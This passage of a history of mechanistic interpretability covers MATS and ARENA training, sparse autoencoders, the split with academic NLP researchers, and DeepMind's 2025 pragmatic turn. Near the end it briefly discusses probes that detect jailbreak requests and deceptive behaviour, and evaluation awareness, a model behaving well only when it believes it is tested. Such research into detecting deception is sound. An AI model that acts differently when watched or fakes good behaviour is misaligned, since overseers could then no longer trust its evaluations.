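The eight people selected would spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, from January to March 2026, again in pairs. Each pair would do its own coding and experiments, write a paper, and meet Nanda for an hour and a half a week. That is 18 hours of meetings per pair, and six hours a week for Nanda across the four pairs. He would mainly contribute what he calls research taste, such as judging which problem is promising, when to give up on an idea and which experiment would rule out another explanation. These skills take years to learn because researchers get little feedback on them, but only minutes to use. If he is right, a few hours of an expert's time can save a beginner months of work, which helps explain how Nanda could supervise so many papers while working full-time running a team at Google DeepMind.

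By his own count, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences. Seven of his former participants were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute. He stressed that experience was not necessary. Five of the eight people in a recent cohort had done hardly any mechanistic interpretability before, while others, such as Arthur Conmy, had already written several papers.

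This is a strong record, but the program was very selective. People who can get an interesting result in 12 hours and then outperform three quarters of a strong group in a sprint might well have succeeded with less help. Nanda acknowledged that his assessment of applicants was very noisy and that some people found the competition stressful. He also tried to make the earlier stages useful to those he turned down. In the same recent cohort, five of them found other MATS mentors after the online phase, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Jay Bailey, who had made the spreadsheet of Nanda's 200 problems, was not chosen for the in-person phase in the winter of 2022–23. He said the training had still helped him decide whether to stay in the field, and he later worked on testing language models at the UK AI Security Institute.

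MATS as a whole may be less open to complete newcomers than this suggests. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, introducing an interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd titled *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, said that applicants in practice need some tangible research output to be admitted. Nanda's application task is one way to produce some.

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis dated 10 May 2026, gives the most detailed figures on admissions. It uses application records and mentors' confidential ratings, so it probably came from someone with access to MATS's internal data, but it names no author or publisher and its findings are best treated as provisional. It reports about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers for the summer 2026 cohort. Scores on a standard programming test predicted who got a place, but among those admitted they were almost uncorrelated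 with mentors' later ratings. Mentors could rate only the people they had admitted, most of whom could program well, so this doesn't show that programming is unimportant.

According to the same analysis, information in the applications explains at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, although its figures for three cohorts are 8%, 34% and 26%. Even at 34%, selectors could predict only a modest part of how well people would do. The comparisons between streams exclude Nanda's because he selects people separately.

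### The head that suppresses copying

Redwood's study of "Mary" and "John" did not explain the negative name-movers, the heads that lower the score of the correct name. In *Copy Suppression*, published in October 2023, Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy, Cody Rushing, Thomas McGrath and Neel Nanda explained what one of them, head 10.7, does on ordinary text.

Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again, because copying a recent word is often a good guess. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves "war" as the better prediction. Unlike an induction head, which uses earlier copies of the current token, this head attends to earlier copies of the token the model is about to predict and makes that prediction less likely. Copying gives the right answer in the "Mary" and "John" task, so the head looks harmful there, but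 on most text it keeps the model from giving repeated words too high a probability.

The researchers found this mechanism in the head's weights as well as in its behaviour. The head's QK circuit matches a predicted token to earlier copies of that token, and its OV circuit reduces the token's logit. To test how much of the head's behaviour this explained, they ran the model on a large sample of web text, keeping only the effects that copy suppression would predict and removing everything else the head did. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

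Their explanation also helped explain the backup heads that had surprised Redwood's team. When researchers disable the name-movers, the model copies the name less strongly, so a head that suppresses copying has less to suppress. Part of the lost score therefore comes back without any spare component taking over. Copy suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the "Mary" and "John" task.

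The result is more general than most circuit studies because it describes what one component does on all kinds of text, while Redwood's team had explained many components but only for one kind of sentence. It also shows how slow the work was, since a paper by five people explained about three quarters of what one of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads does.

Nanda mentored the three lead authors in MATS, but two of them were not new to the field. McDougall had founded ARENA, and Conmy had helped lead the study that found the negative heads. Rushing was an undergraduate. McDougall later spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team before joining Google DeepMind. Conmy also worked at Google DeepMind, where he led a team under Nanda, and MATS's profile *Arthur Conmy* now lists him as a mentor and a researcher at Anthropic. Rushing moved from interpretability to AI control, working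 with Redwood.

### Sparse autoencoders and Lee Sharkey's stream

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* was probably the paper that changed the field most. Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey published it in September 2023. Sharkey and two colleagues at the AI company Conjecture had proposed the method in December 2022 and tried it mainly on artificial data, where they knew the right features in advance. Cunningham first replicated their work on small transformers. The new paper applied the method to models with 70 million and 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of language models that anyone can download.

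A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes a longer list of feature activations f, from which it tries to reconstruct x:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Wᵀf

Training adjusts W and b to reduce two quantities together:

‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by α, penalises the network for using features, so most entries of f are zero on any given text. If the superposition hypothesis is right, this should help separate the overlapping features, because only a few of the many features are needed to describe each activation.

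To judge thousands of features without reading examples for each one, Cunningham and his co-authors used a method from OpenAI. One language model writes an explanation of a feature based on texts that activate it, and another uses the explanation to predict the feature's activations on other texts. The score measures how closely the predictions match the actual activations. The autoencoder's features scored better than individual neurons and better than directions found by standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in the early layers and had nearly disappeared by the last one.

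The team also returned to the "Mary" and "John" task. They swapped features between runs with different names, a form of activation patching, and could change the answer with smaller edits than they needed with directions from a standard statistical method. This was better evidence than the readable explanations because it showed that the features affected the model's output.

The autoencoder's reconstruction left out information that the model used. When the researchers replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller model with the reconstruction, the model's predictions became much worse. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, rose from 25 to 40.

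MATS deserves only part of the credit. Cunningham listed MATS and EleutherAI, a non-profit that had trained the Pythia models, among his affiliations. Ewart and Riggs also listed EleutherAI, and Sharkey was by then at Apollo Research. The method would almost certainly have spread without the trainees' paper, because Anthropic published a larger study of sparse autoencoders, on a one-layer model, a few weeks later. But the trainees' paper showed that people outside a large company could use the method on models with several layers. Cunningham later joined Anthropic's interpretability team.

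Sharkey was among the MATS mentors who returned for the winter of 2023–24. In summer 2024, he and Jan Kulveit mentored Kola Ayonrinde, who wrote *Interpretability as Compression* with Michael Pearce and Sharkey. The paper argues that making features ever rarer is the wrong goal for a sparse autoencoder, because the autoencoder can achieve it by having an enormous number of very specific features.

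Naming one feature out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information, and naming one out of about a million takes 20. An autoencoder with a million features must therefore use half as many features per activation as one with 1,024 to keep its descriptions the same length, ignoring the bits needed to say how active each feature is. Ayonrinde and his co-authors proposed choosing the autoencoder whose descriptions are shortest overall for a given accuracy.

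They tried this on pictures of handwritten digits. An autoencoder with very many features can memorise whole digits, and one with too few has to build each digit from many small fragments. The shortest descriptions used features that represented substantial line segments, which a person might also use to describe a digit. Digits are much simpler than a language model's activations, so this illustrates the principle but doesn't solve the problem for large models.

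### Joseph Bloom's software

Sparse autoencoders were harder for beginners to try than activation patching, because a researcher had to train a separate autoencoder for each layer of a model before studying a single feature. Joseph Bloom made this much easier by working on a code library, `mats_sae_training`, in Nanda's stream in the winter of 2023–24. The library became SAELens, which people can use to train sparse autoencoders, download ones that others have trained, and run them inside a language model.

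In February 2024 Bloom released autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, with about 25,000 features each. Anyone with a coding notebook could now look up which features were active on a sentence, switch one off and see how the model's prediction changed. SAELens made sparse autoencoders easier to study, much as TransformerLens had done for attention heads. Sharing autoencoders also meant that many people would study the same few sets, so any faults in them could affect many results.

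*A is for Absorption* revealed one such fault. It began as a project that Bloom supervised at LASR Labs, a London research programme similar to MATS. The team looked for features that detect a word's first letter, which is easy to check. They found features that seemed to represent "starts with S" but did not activate on certain S words, such as "short", because a more specific feature for the word represented its first letter instead. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate the "starts with S" feature would see only words beginning with S and miss the gaps.

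Bloom was another trainee who had already worked in interpretability before joining MATS. He had studied computational biology and statistics at the University of Melbourne, carried out his own interpretability project on decision transformers and maintained TransformerLens. In the summer of 2023, months before he joined MATS, he was advising ARENA participants on their final projects. At MATS he had a mentor, collaborators and time, and he built a tool that benefited many other people. He now heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute.

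### What happened to MATS participants as a group

In 2024, MATS surveyed participants from its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a 46% response rate. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI safety, another 29% were doing independent research on it, and 68% had published something since joining, most often a LessWrong post. Of those who answered a question about their publications, 78% thought their work possibly or probably would not have existed without MATS. These results cover all of AI safety rather than interpretability alone, and people who had left the field may have been less likely to reply.

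Respondents generally valued the people they had met most. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value for 72%, and 82% said the same of their fellow participants. A few would have been better off elsewhere. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer in their old job, and another said the experience had made them feel out of place in AI safety and slowed their involvement.

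MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Only a summary is public, in the same unsigned analysis of admissions. According to the analysis, participation was voluntary and successful alumni were more likely to respond. Its table of outcomes covers 106 respondents from the fourth programme onwards. With the cohorts combined, about 64% of these respondents had published something and about a third had a paper at a leading conference.

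The job figures in this table are hard to believe. In the cohort labelled 8.1, 94% of respondents supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company. Some people may fit both descriptions, but the overlap in several cohorts is so large that the categories are probably defined differently from what their names suggest. The summary also states that alumni credited connections and credentials more often than skills. This is true only if a stronger CV (30 mentions), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21) are added together, since improved skill was the most common single answer, with 32 mentions.

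MATS now counts 631 participants since late 2021, more than 220 research papers and over 19,000 citations. It says that 75% of alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security, but doesn't explain how it tracked people or counted those it could not find. It lists sparse autoencoders among the research areas its participants helped develop, which is a fair description of their role. MATS reports a more definite result for the 36 people who stayed on for a four-month extension in 2024, 75% of whom published their results as a paper, a forum post or code.

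### Was too much of the training in interpretability?

The share of participants working on interpretability rose quickly. MATS classed a fifth of the final projects from summer 2023 as mechanistic interpretability. At the closing event of the next programme, in winter 2023–24, 37% of the presentations involved mechanistic interpretability and 52% involved interpretability of any kind. Interpretability filled the first day of the event.

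MATS staff thought this was too much. Nobody knew which line of research would make AI systems safer, so the staff wanted to support several. The programme was also large enough to influence the whole field. Staff estimated that around 500 people did technical AI safety research at the time, and MATS was training about 60 at once. If half of each cohort learned interpretability, many more people would soon be looking for jobs, grants and students in that area, whatever its merits.

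There were also reasons to favour interpretability. It had more interested applicants and more willing mentors than any other subject, and MATS believed that mentors were the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. Turning away a good interpretability mentor would not have produced a good mentor in another subject. Beginners could also get results in interpretability with little computing power. O'Rourke and McDougall gave similar reasons for the large share of interpretability in ARENA in 2023, but they thought the course should be more balanced. They suspected that the field was popular with new researchers partly because programmes like theirs had produced so much teaching material for it.

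MATS planned to reduce interpretability's share of its programme from 44% in the winter to 35% in summer 2024, with more places for research on supervising and controlling AI systems. The 44% comes from a count of participants' research, which gives a lower figure than the count of presentations. One mentor counted 11 people working on mechanistic interpretability among that summer's 39 mentors, compared with about eight of 23 in the winter. Their share of mentors fell from roughly 35% to 28%, but their number rose because the programme had grown.

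No comparable figure seems to have been published for later cohorts. MATS now has seven tracks, on subjects that include policy, biological risks and computer security. Interpretability is in the empirical track, along with control, oversight, evaluations and other experimental work. Interpretability's share of the program has probably fallen, though the number of people working on it may not have.

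ARENA has also added other subjects, but interpretability has remained the most popular part of the course. In early 2026, 15 of 29 participants named it as their favourite. In the summer it received nine of 26 votes, to reinforcement learning's eight. One summer participant asked whether ARENA should teach less of it because the industry's priorities were changing.

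## How the new community met academic language-model interpretability, 2023–2026

The trainees who entered through ARENA and MATS joined a line of research older than the Distill thread. Academics in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016. They asked many of the same questions and used many of the same methods as the mechanistic interpretability community, but the two groups had little contact until 2023.

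### What NLP researchers had already done

The first academic interpretability studies of language models predate the wide use of transformers. Most examined what recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, had learned about grammar. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of the researchers struggled at first to find an audience. In 2018 the researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). By 2020 the ACL's main conference had a separate interpretability track.

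Transformers gave NLP researchers more to study, because anyone can plot which words an attention head attends to. In 2019 several teams found that attention in BERT, then the most studied language model, was related to grammatical structure, and one team showed that the relationship was causal. Others objected that an attention pattern may not explain a model's output, and Wiegreffe joined the debate. Researchers also linked individual neurons to sentiment, syntax and bias, and many tested the link by changing the neuron. Critics replied that one cannot reduce a large model to a sum of single neurons, partly because many neurons are polysemantic, like the Distill group's cat-and-car neuron.

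### Probes, and how they misled people

The probe was one of the field's standard tools. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the fifth layer of a model represents which words are nouns. They run many sentences through the model, save the layer's vector h for each word, and label each word 1 if it is a noun and 0 if it is not. Then they train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the vector:

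p = σ(w · h + b)

Here p is the estimated probability that the word is a noun, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. If the probe also correctly labels words in new sentences, the vectors must contain information about nouns. Barez and colleagues date the best years of this research to 2016–2019, when it produced a long catalogue of what model activations contain.

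High probe scores turned out to be weaker evidence about language models than they seemed. Some researchers ran probes on random vectors for comparison, and in many badly designed experiments the probes appeared to extract more from the random vectors than from the trained model. Probes can score well on random vectors because, if each word has its own fixed vector, the vector still identifies the word. "Kitchen" is nearly always a noun, so a probe with enough examples can memorise that its vector goes with the label "noun". The probe's accuracy then reflects what it has learned rather than anything in the language model. A score of 95% is therefore nearly worthless if random vectors give 94%, though it would be impressive if they gave 60%. NLP researchers responded with better baselines and with probes too simple to memorise much.

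*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) states the premise behind probing, which is that a network acquires no new information while it processes a text and only transforms its input. This premise also shows probing's weakness. The information was already in the input, so finding it again in layer 5 does not show that the model uses it. Some NLP researchers had begun to check their probes by intervening on the model as early as 2018.

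Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, because a feature that people can interpret may still play no part in the model's answer. Cunningham and his co-authors tested for this by swapping features in the "Mary" and "John" task. Researchers who had followed the arguments over probing would have known to ask for such a test.

### Why the two groups missed each other

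Saphra and Wiegreffe call the division a historical accident. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in computer vision, where circuits were a real departure from existing methods. When his group turned to language models in 2021, the subject already had its own researchers, conferences and disputes. Machine learning researchers generally took little notice of NLP at the time. Saphra had found that over three times as many papers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) referred to the leading computer vision conference as to any ACL conference.

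Many of the people who followed Olah's group came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many joined because they believed that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. They rarely published even a preprint, and some AI safety researchers advised against publishing because it might speed up AI development. Academics who kept up with their field through conferences had no reason to come across this work. The newcomers may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

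Free teaching material probably made this worse. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides, including one of Nanda's, often began their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. A reader could have learned from such a guide how to find an induction head without learning that probes need baselines. Short reading lists had helped make the field quick to enter, and the older work was an obvious thing to leave out.

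Most of this history comes from one side. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, were writing about events barely two years old, and took much of their evidence for the quarrel from social media posts. They did discuss their paper with Nanda and Olah before publishing it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give a similar account, but they rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

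### Who first used activation patching?

NLP researchers complained most often that the newcomers kept rediscovering things. Activation patching is the clearest technical example. In his 2022 guide to the field, Nanda credited it to ROME, a paper that Meng and colleagues had published that year. They used patching to find where a language model stores facts, and then edited those facts. But Saphra and Wiegreffe note that two groups, led by Vig and by Geiger, had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

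The earlier work draws on causal mediation analysis, which researchers use to find out how a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure directly or by helping patients sleep. Sleep is then a possible mediator, and the analysis estimates how much of the drop in blood pressure comes from better sleep. In a language model, the prompt is the cause, the prediction is the effect, and a neuron or an attention head is the mediator. Unlike a doctor, the researcher can set the mediator to any value and run the model again on the same prompt.

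In the usual form of patching, according to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the activation comes from a clean run, which the model gets right, and goes into a corrupted one, where an altered prompt makes the model fail. One can then calculate how much of the damage the copied activation repairs:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the right answer's logit is 4 higher than the wrong one's in the clean run, 2 lower in the corrupted run and 1 higher in the patched run, patching the activation has restored (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half, of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. Beginners who swapped "Hart" for "Carroll" in StefanHex's tutorial were doing much the same thing. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's list of milestones places the first application of mediation analysis to GPT-2 in 2020, two years before ROME.

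Wrongly dating the start of patching to 2022 misassigns credit, and it also gives students no reason to look up mediation analysis, where people had already thought about what such an experiment can establish. Nanda's guide also classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but placed ROME, which he named as its source, outside the field. There is no obvious technical reason for this distinction.

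Other academics complained in public. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, said that Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others had written an important new paper but ignored about five years of work on the same topics. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite his remark as a criticism of the mechanistic community. But the organisers of the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) did not count the paper's approach, representation engineering, as part of their field, and their call for papers listed it among the non-mechanistic methods that the field ought to beat.

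### The newcomers' reply

According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the newcomers answered that their detailed, mechanistic explanations gave a deeper understanding of models. This is a good answer for induction heads, because NLP researchers had described what single heads attend to, whereas the Anthropic group explained how one head uses the output of another. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this went further than earlier work and say it excited NLP researchers. The answer is much weaker for probing and patching, where the newcomers were using the academics' own tools. Nanda had instead argued in his guide that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, which may well be true but describes the people more than their methods.

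The newcomers also began publishing at general machine learning conferences, where the study of addition and the "Mary" and "John" circuit appeared in 2023 and the trainees' paper on sparse autoencoders in 2024. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, held partly to discuss the divide, Nanda conceded that they had not made the same effort to publish at specialised NLP venues. ACL's policy on preprints had been one deterrent, but ACL had removed it by 2024. Belinkov posted an open invitation, pointing out that every main NLP conference had an interpretability track and asking the newcomers to submit even if they disagreed with other approaches.

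They also corrected the credit for activation patching. Nanda was one of the seven organisers of the 2024 workshop, whose call for papers lists Vig and colleagues' 2020 paper first among work on the technique.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By then people used the word "mechanistic" in different senses. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four, two technical and two cultural. The table applies them to three kinds of work.

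| Use of "mechanistic interpretability" | An NLP group's probing study, 2019 | An NLP group's patching study, 2020 | A newcomer's forum post that explains a model from its answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | No | Yes | No |
| Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural: any research from the newcomers' community | No | No | Yes |
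| Broad cultural: all interpretability research | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The narrow cultural use of "mechanistic" is unusual because it classifies a paper by who wrote it. Saphra and Wiegreffe use it to distinguish the two communities. They count a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic or AI safety community, and as NLP interpretability if those authors have close ties to ACL's interpretability researchers. Andreas suspected in 2024 that the distinction mainly reflected social networks.

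Some researchers have tried to make the technical meaning even stricter by requiring a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Even induction heads would not qualify, because a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises that the text is repeating and how the copied token becomes the prediction. Few people have adopted the rule, which would exclude most of the field's early work.

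The broad cultural use of the term spread for practical reasons. Students looking for supervisors and funders looking for projects had heard of mechanistic interpretability. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed in 2024 that it was the topic that excited people about to start a PhD. An academic who had studied attention heads since 2019 could reach these students by calling the same work mechanistic. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka wrote in late 2025 that academia had not broadly adopted the term, but the workshops suggest that Saphra and Wiegreffe were closer to the truth, at least for people who study language models.

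### From separate workshops to shared ones

The first open workshop took place at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. The announcement on the Alignment Forum, *Mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at ICML 2024* (2024), called it the field's first academic workshop and "a lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. The organisers wanted to connect what they described as fairly separate threads of work in industry and academia, each with its own notation. The panel included Saphra, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, Arthur Conmy, and Atticus Geiger, whose group had used patching in 2020. The workshop accepted 93 papers, roughly two thirds of the more than 140 submissions reported on the following year's workshop page (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025).

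A regional series of meetings, New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI), began in the same year. According to the programme for the first meeting (NEMI, 2024), the physicist Max Tegmark gave the welcome and one panel discussed how the field could help keep AI safe. The senior committee for the second meeting, at Northeastern University in August 2025, included Andreas and Najoung Kim. The organisers named circuit analysis and reverse-engineering as the subject but welcomed submissions on every aspect of interpretability, and they listed probes and activation patching together (NEMI, 2025).

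Boston University hosted the third meeting on 14 August 2026. The senior committee included Saphra, who had moved to the university, and Aaron Mueller (NEMI, 2026). The meeting drew over 100 submissions and nearly 300 attendees, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026), which describes this as significant growth on earlier years. This time the panel discussed what interpretability and the natural sciences could offer each other.

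The newcomers' main event, the second international workshop, had the largest known attendance. It was held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in San Diego in December 2025 and drew over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third workshop at ICML 2026 in Seoul. NeurIPS lists Wiegreffe and Nanda among the organisers. Wiegreffe was one of the two critics who had published a history of the split a year earlier, and the other would soon help to run the event in Boston.

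There was also some movement in the other direction, though it is harder to measure. The eighth BlackboxNLP workshop met in Suzhou in November 2025, and Mueller and Kim were among the editors of its proceedings (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*). The first of the 28 full papers listed in BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* presents a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. NLP researchers still make more use of linguistics and of automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, while the newcomers favour circuits and the study of how models change during training.

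### How much did the field grow?

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched academic databases for the field's name. In Web of Science they found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, although they are inconsistent about which search term produced the last figure. By these counts, publications on mechanistic interpretability grew more than sevenfold in two years, while those on the wider subject of "explainable artificial intelligence" roughly doubled, from 934 to 1,963.

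The totals are too low, since the one-day workshop in Vienna accepted four times as many papers as Web of Science lists for all of 2024. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka acknowledge this problem, which they call exclusion. Many relevant papers never use the search term, and the databases do not cover blogs and forums. The searches also return irrelevant papers, the opposite problem, called broadness. Most results from the medical database PubMed concerned mechanistic explanations in medicine, including a study that combined machine learning with models of brain tumours.

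The growth rate is less reliable than the totals, because use of the label was changing too. Suppose 100 interpretability papers appear in one year, ten of them labelled mechanistic, and 120 appear the next year, 60 of them with the label. Research has grown by a fifth, but a search for the label finds six times as many papers. The newcomers' move from forums to conferences can also inflate the growth rate. Web of Science doesn't include a circuit study posted on LessWrong in 2022, but it may count the same kind of study presented at a conference in 2024, so the total can rise without any increase in research.

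Workshop organisers have widened the category as well. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), sent to authors the day before the NeurIPS deadline, advertised an "Expanded Scope". The organisers have also loosened the rules on eligible papers. In 2024 they turned away work that a peer-reviewed conference had already accepted, but the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited papers from the main ICML conference and papers under review at NeurIPS. A rise in submissions between those years would therefore partly reflect the looser rules, and one paper could be counted at several meetings. Attendance doesn't depend on the submission rules, but it includes people who came out of curiosity, and some of the 300 people in Boston had probably been among the 600 in San Diego.

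Researchers can also relabel older work as mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, write that scattered communities have converged on the term, and they now treat work by Geoffrey Hinton from 1986 and Jeffrey Elman from 1991 as part of the field's history. Counting such work consistently would add many papers to the early years and make the measured growth rate much lower.

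Machine learning as a whole was also expanding. ICML received 247 workshop proposals for its 2026 conference, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44 (ICML, 2026). An interpretability meeting could therefore have grown by half that year without growing faster than the rest of the field.

Relabelling is unlikely to explain all of the growth. Saphra and Wiegreffe had good reason to play down the newcomers' contribution, yet they credit the newcomers with much of the recent growth in interpretability research and with its new popularity. A proper estimate would need a fixed set of venues, including the forums, and would classify each paper by its method rather than its label. It would also separate new researchers from established ones who had changed their label. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's counts do neither. Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule for sorting lead authors by how they entered the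 field would be a reasonable place to start, although it gets harder to apply each year as students train with supervisors from both groups.

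## How the field's teachers and researchers changed course, 2025–2026

As the workshops grew, many researchers lost confidence in sparse autoencoders, the method that a large share of the newcomers had come to work on. In 2023 the method had seemed to offer a way to break any model's activations into readable parts, which researchers could then join into circuits. Even the optimists expected this to take a long time. In July 2024 a researcher on Anthropic's interpretability team listed five more hurdles to clear before the final challenge of understanding the network.

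Researchers then began to doubt the features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's account from September 2026, describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God". On closer inspection, such a feature might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text unrelated to religion. Teams that broke down the same model also found different features. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers couldn't settle the matter by examining the features more closely. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind decided to test whether the features were useful for anything.

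### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in 2025. The team included McDougall, Conmy and Lieberum, so several people who had written the field's teaching material or found its best-known circuits were now testing its most popular tool. They reasoned that sparse autoencoders should already make some practical task easier if they were ever going to serve ambitious purposes.

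The task they chose was to detect harmful intent in a user's request. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, the same classifier that NLP researchers had used for years, which gives a weight to every number in the activation vector. The team compared it with a sparse probe, which uses only k of the autoencoder's features:

p = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_k f_k + b)

Here p is the estimated probability that the request is harmful, and the f's are the activations of the chosen features. The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on requests like those in its training data. They expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier with a few meaningful inputs has less opportunity to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

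They used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and took activations from layer 20. The 4,046 training examples mixed harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful ones contained jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals. The team also made harmless requests that looked harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous question. The 3,850 examples in the unfamiliar set came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and disguises.

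The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, the sparse probe was nearly perfect on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

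One reason was that the autoencoder discarded information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's performance fell by less than 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. After the extra training on chat data, the drop on unfamiliar requests was still 0.039.

The autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. An early version of the sparse probe relied on a feature for question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. They cleaned the data before the final comparison, which helped the linear probe too, so the result somewhat understates what the autoencoders contributed. But other researchers had found that they could catch such flaws with a linear probe by looking at the texts that most activate it.

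This result covered only one concept in one model, and harmful intent may be a poor choice of concept. If it is a loose mixture of many ideas, even a perfect autoencoder would have no small set of features for it. Smith and colleagues considered this explanation, and also the possibility that their autoencoders had learned the right concepts badly. They could not tell which was correct, and said they would not have changed direction because of this result alone.

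Some of the other evidence came from Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, trainees in Nanda's MATS stream who led *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They tested sparse probes on many different datasets and in conditions that should have favoured them, such as scarce data and wrong labels. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the pair called the results "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier forum post on the project, and concluded that sparse probes did not consistently beat the alternatives. Other groups had disappointing results when they used autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things. Apollo Research found that linear probes were also better at detecting deceptive behaviour. In one exception, an Anthropic team found autoencoders slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse.

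The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing research on sparse autoencoders, though it kept them as a tool, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. Later work has mostly supported this decision. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features, since it can reconstruct its input fairly well from mostly wrong ones.

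Peng, Movva and colleagues accept most of this in the best defence of the method, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argue that autoencoders may be poor for acting on concepts a researcher already has in mind but are especially good for finding unexpected ones. The DeepMind test fits this view rather well. The linear probe was better at detecting harmful intent, for which the researchers had labels, while the autoencoder revealed the question marks, which nobody had been looking for.

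### Nanda's case for the pragmatic turn

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's year-long move from ambitious reverse engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability, and urged other researchers with the same goals to follow. A pragmatic researcher starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and suits an interpretability researcher's skills. The researcher may use methods that aren't mechanistic, and measures progress on a proxy task, a test on today's models that stands in for the eventual goal.

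*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) used evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as an example. Safety researchers worry about it because a model might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. When Anthropic worked on this problem in a Claude Sonnet model, simple steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations, worked better than more complex methods. A researcher committed to reverse engineering might never have tried such a simple method.

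Nanda had several reasons for the turn, of which the autoencoder results were the most visible. He no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what an AI system is thinking. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summed up his position by calling the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". Nanda's team also thought that many goals did not require complete understanding. For example, a decent approximation of what happens inside a model may be enough to tell whether it is faking its good behaviour.

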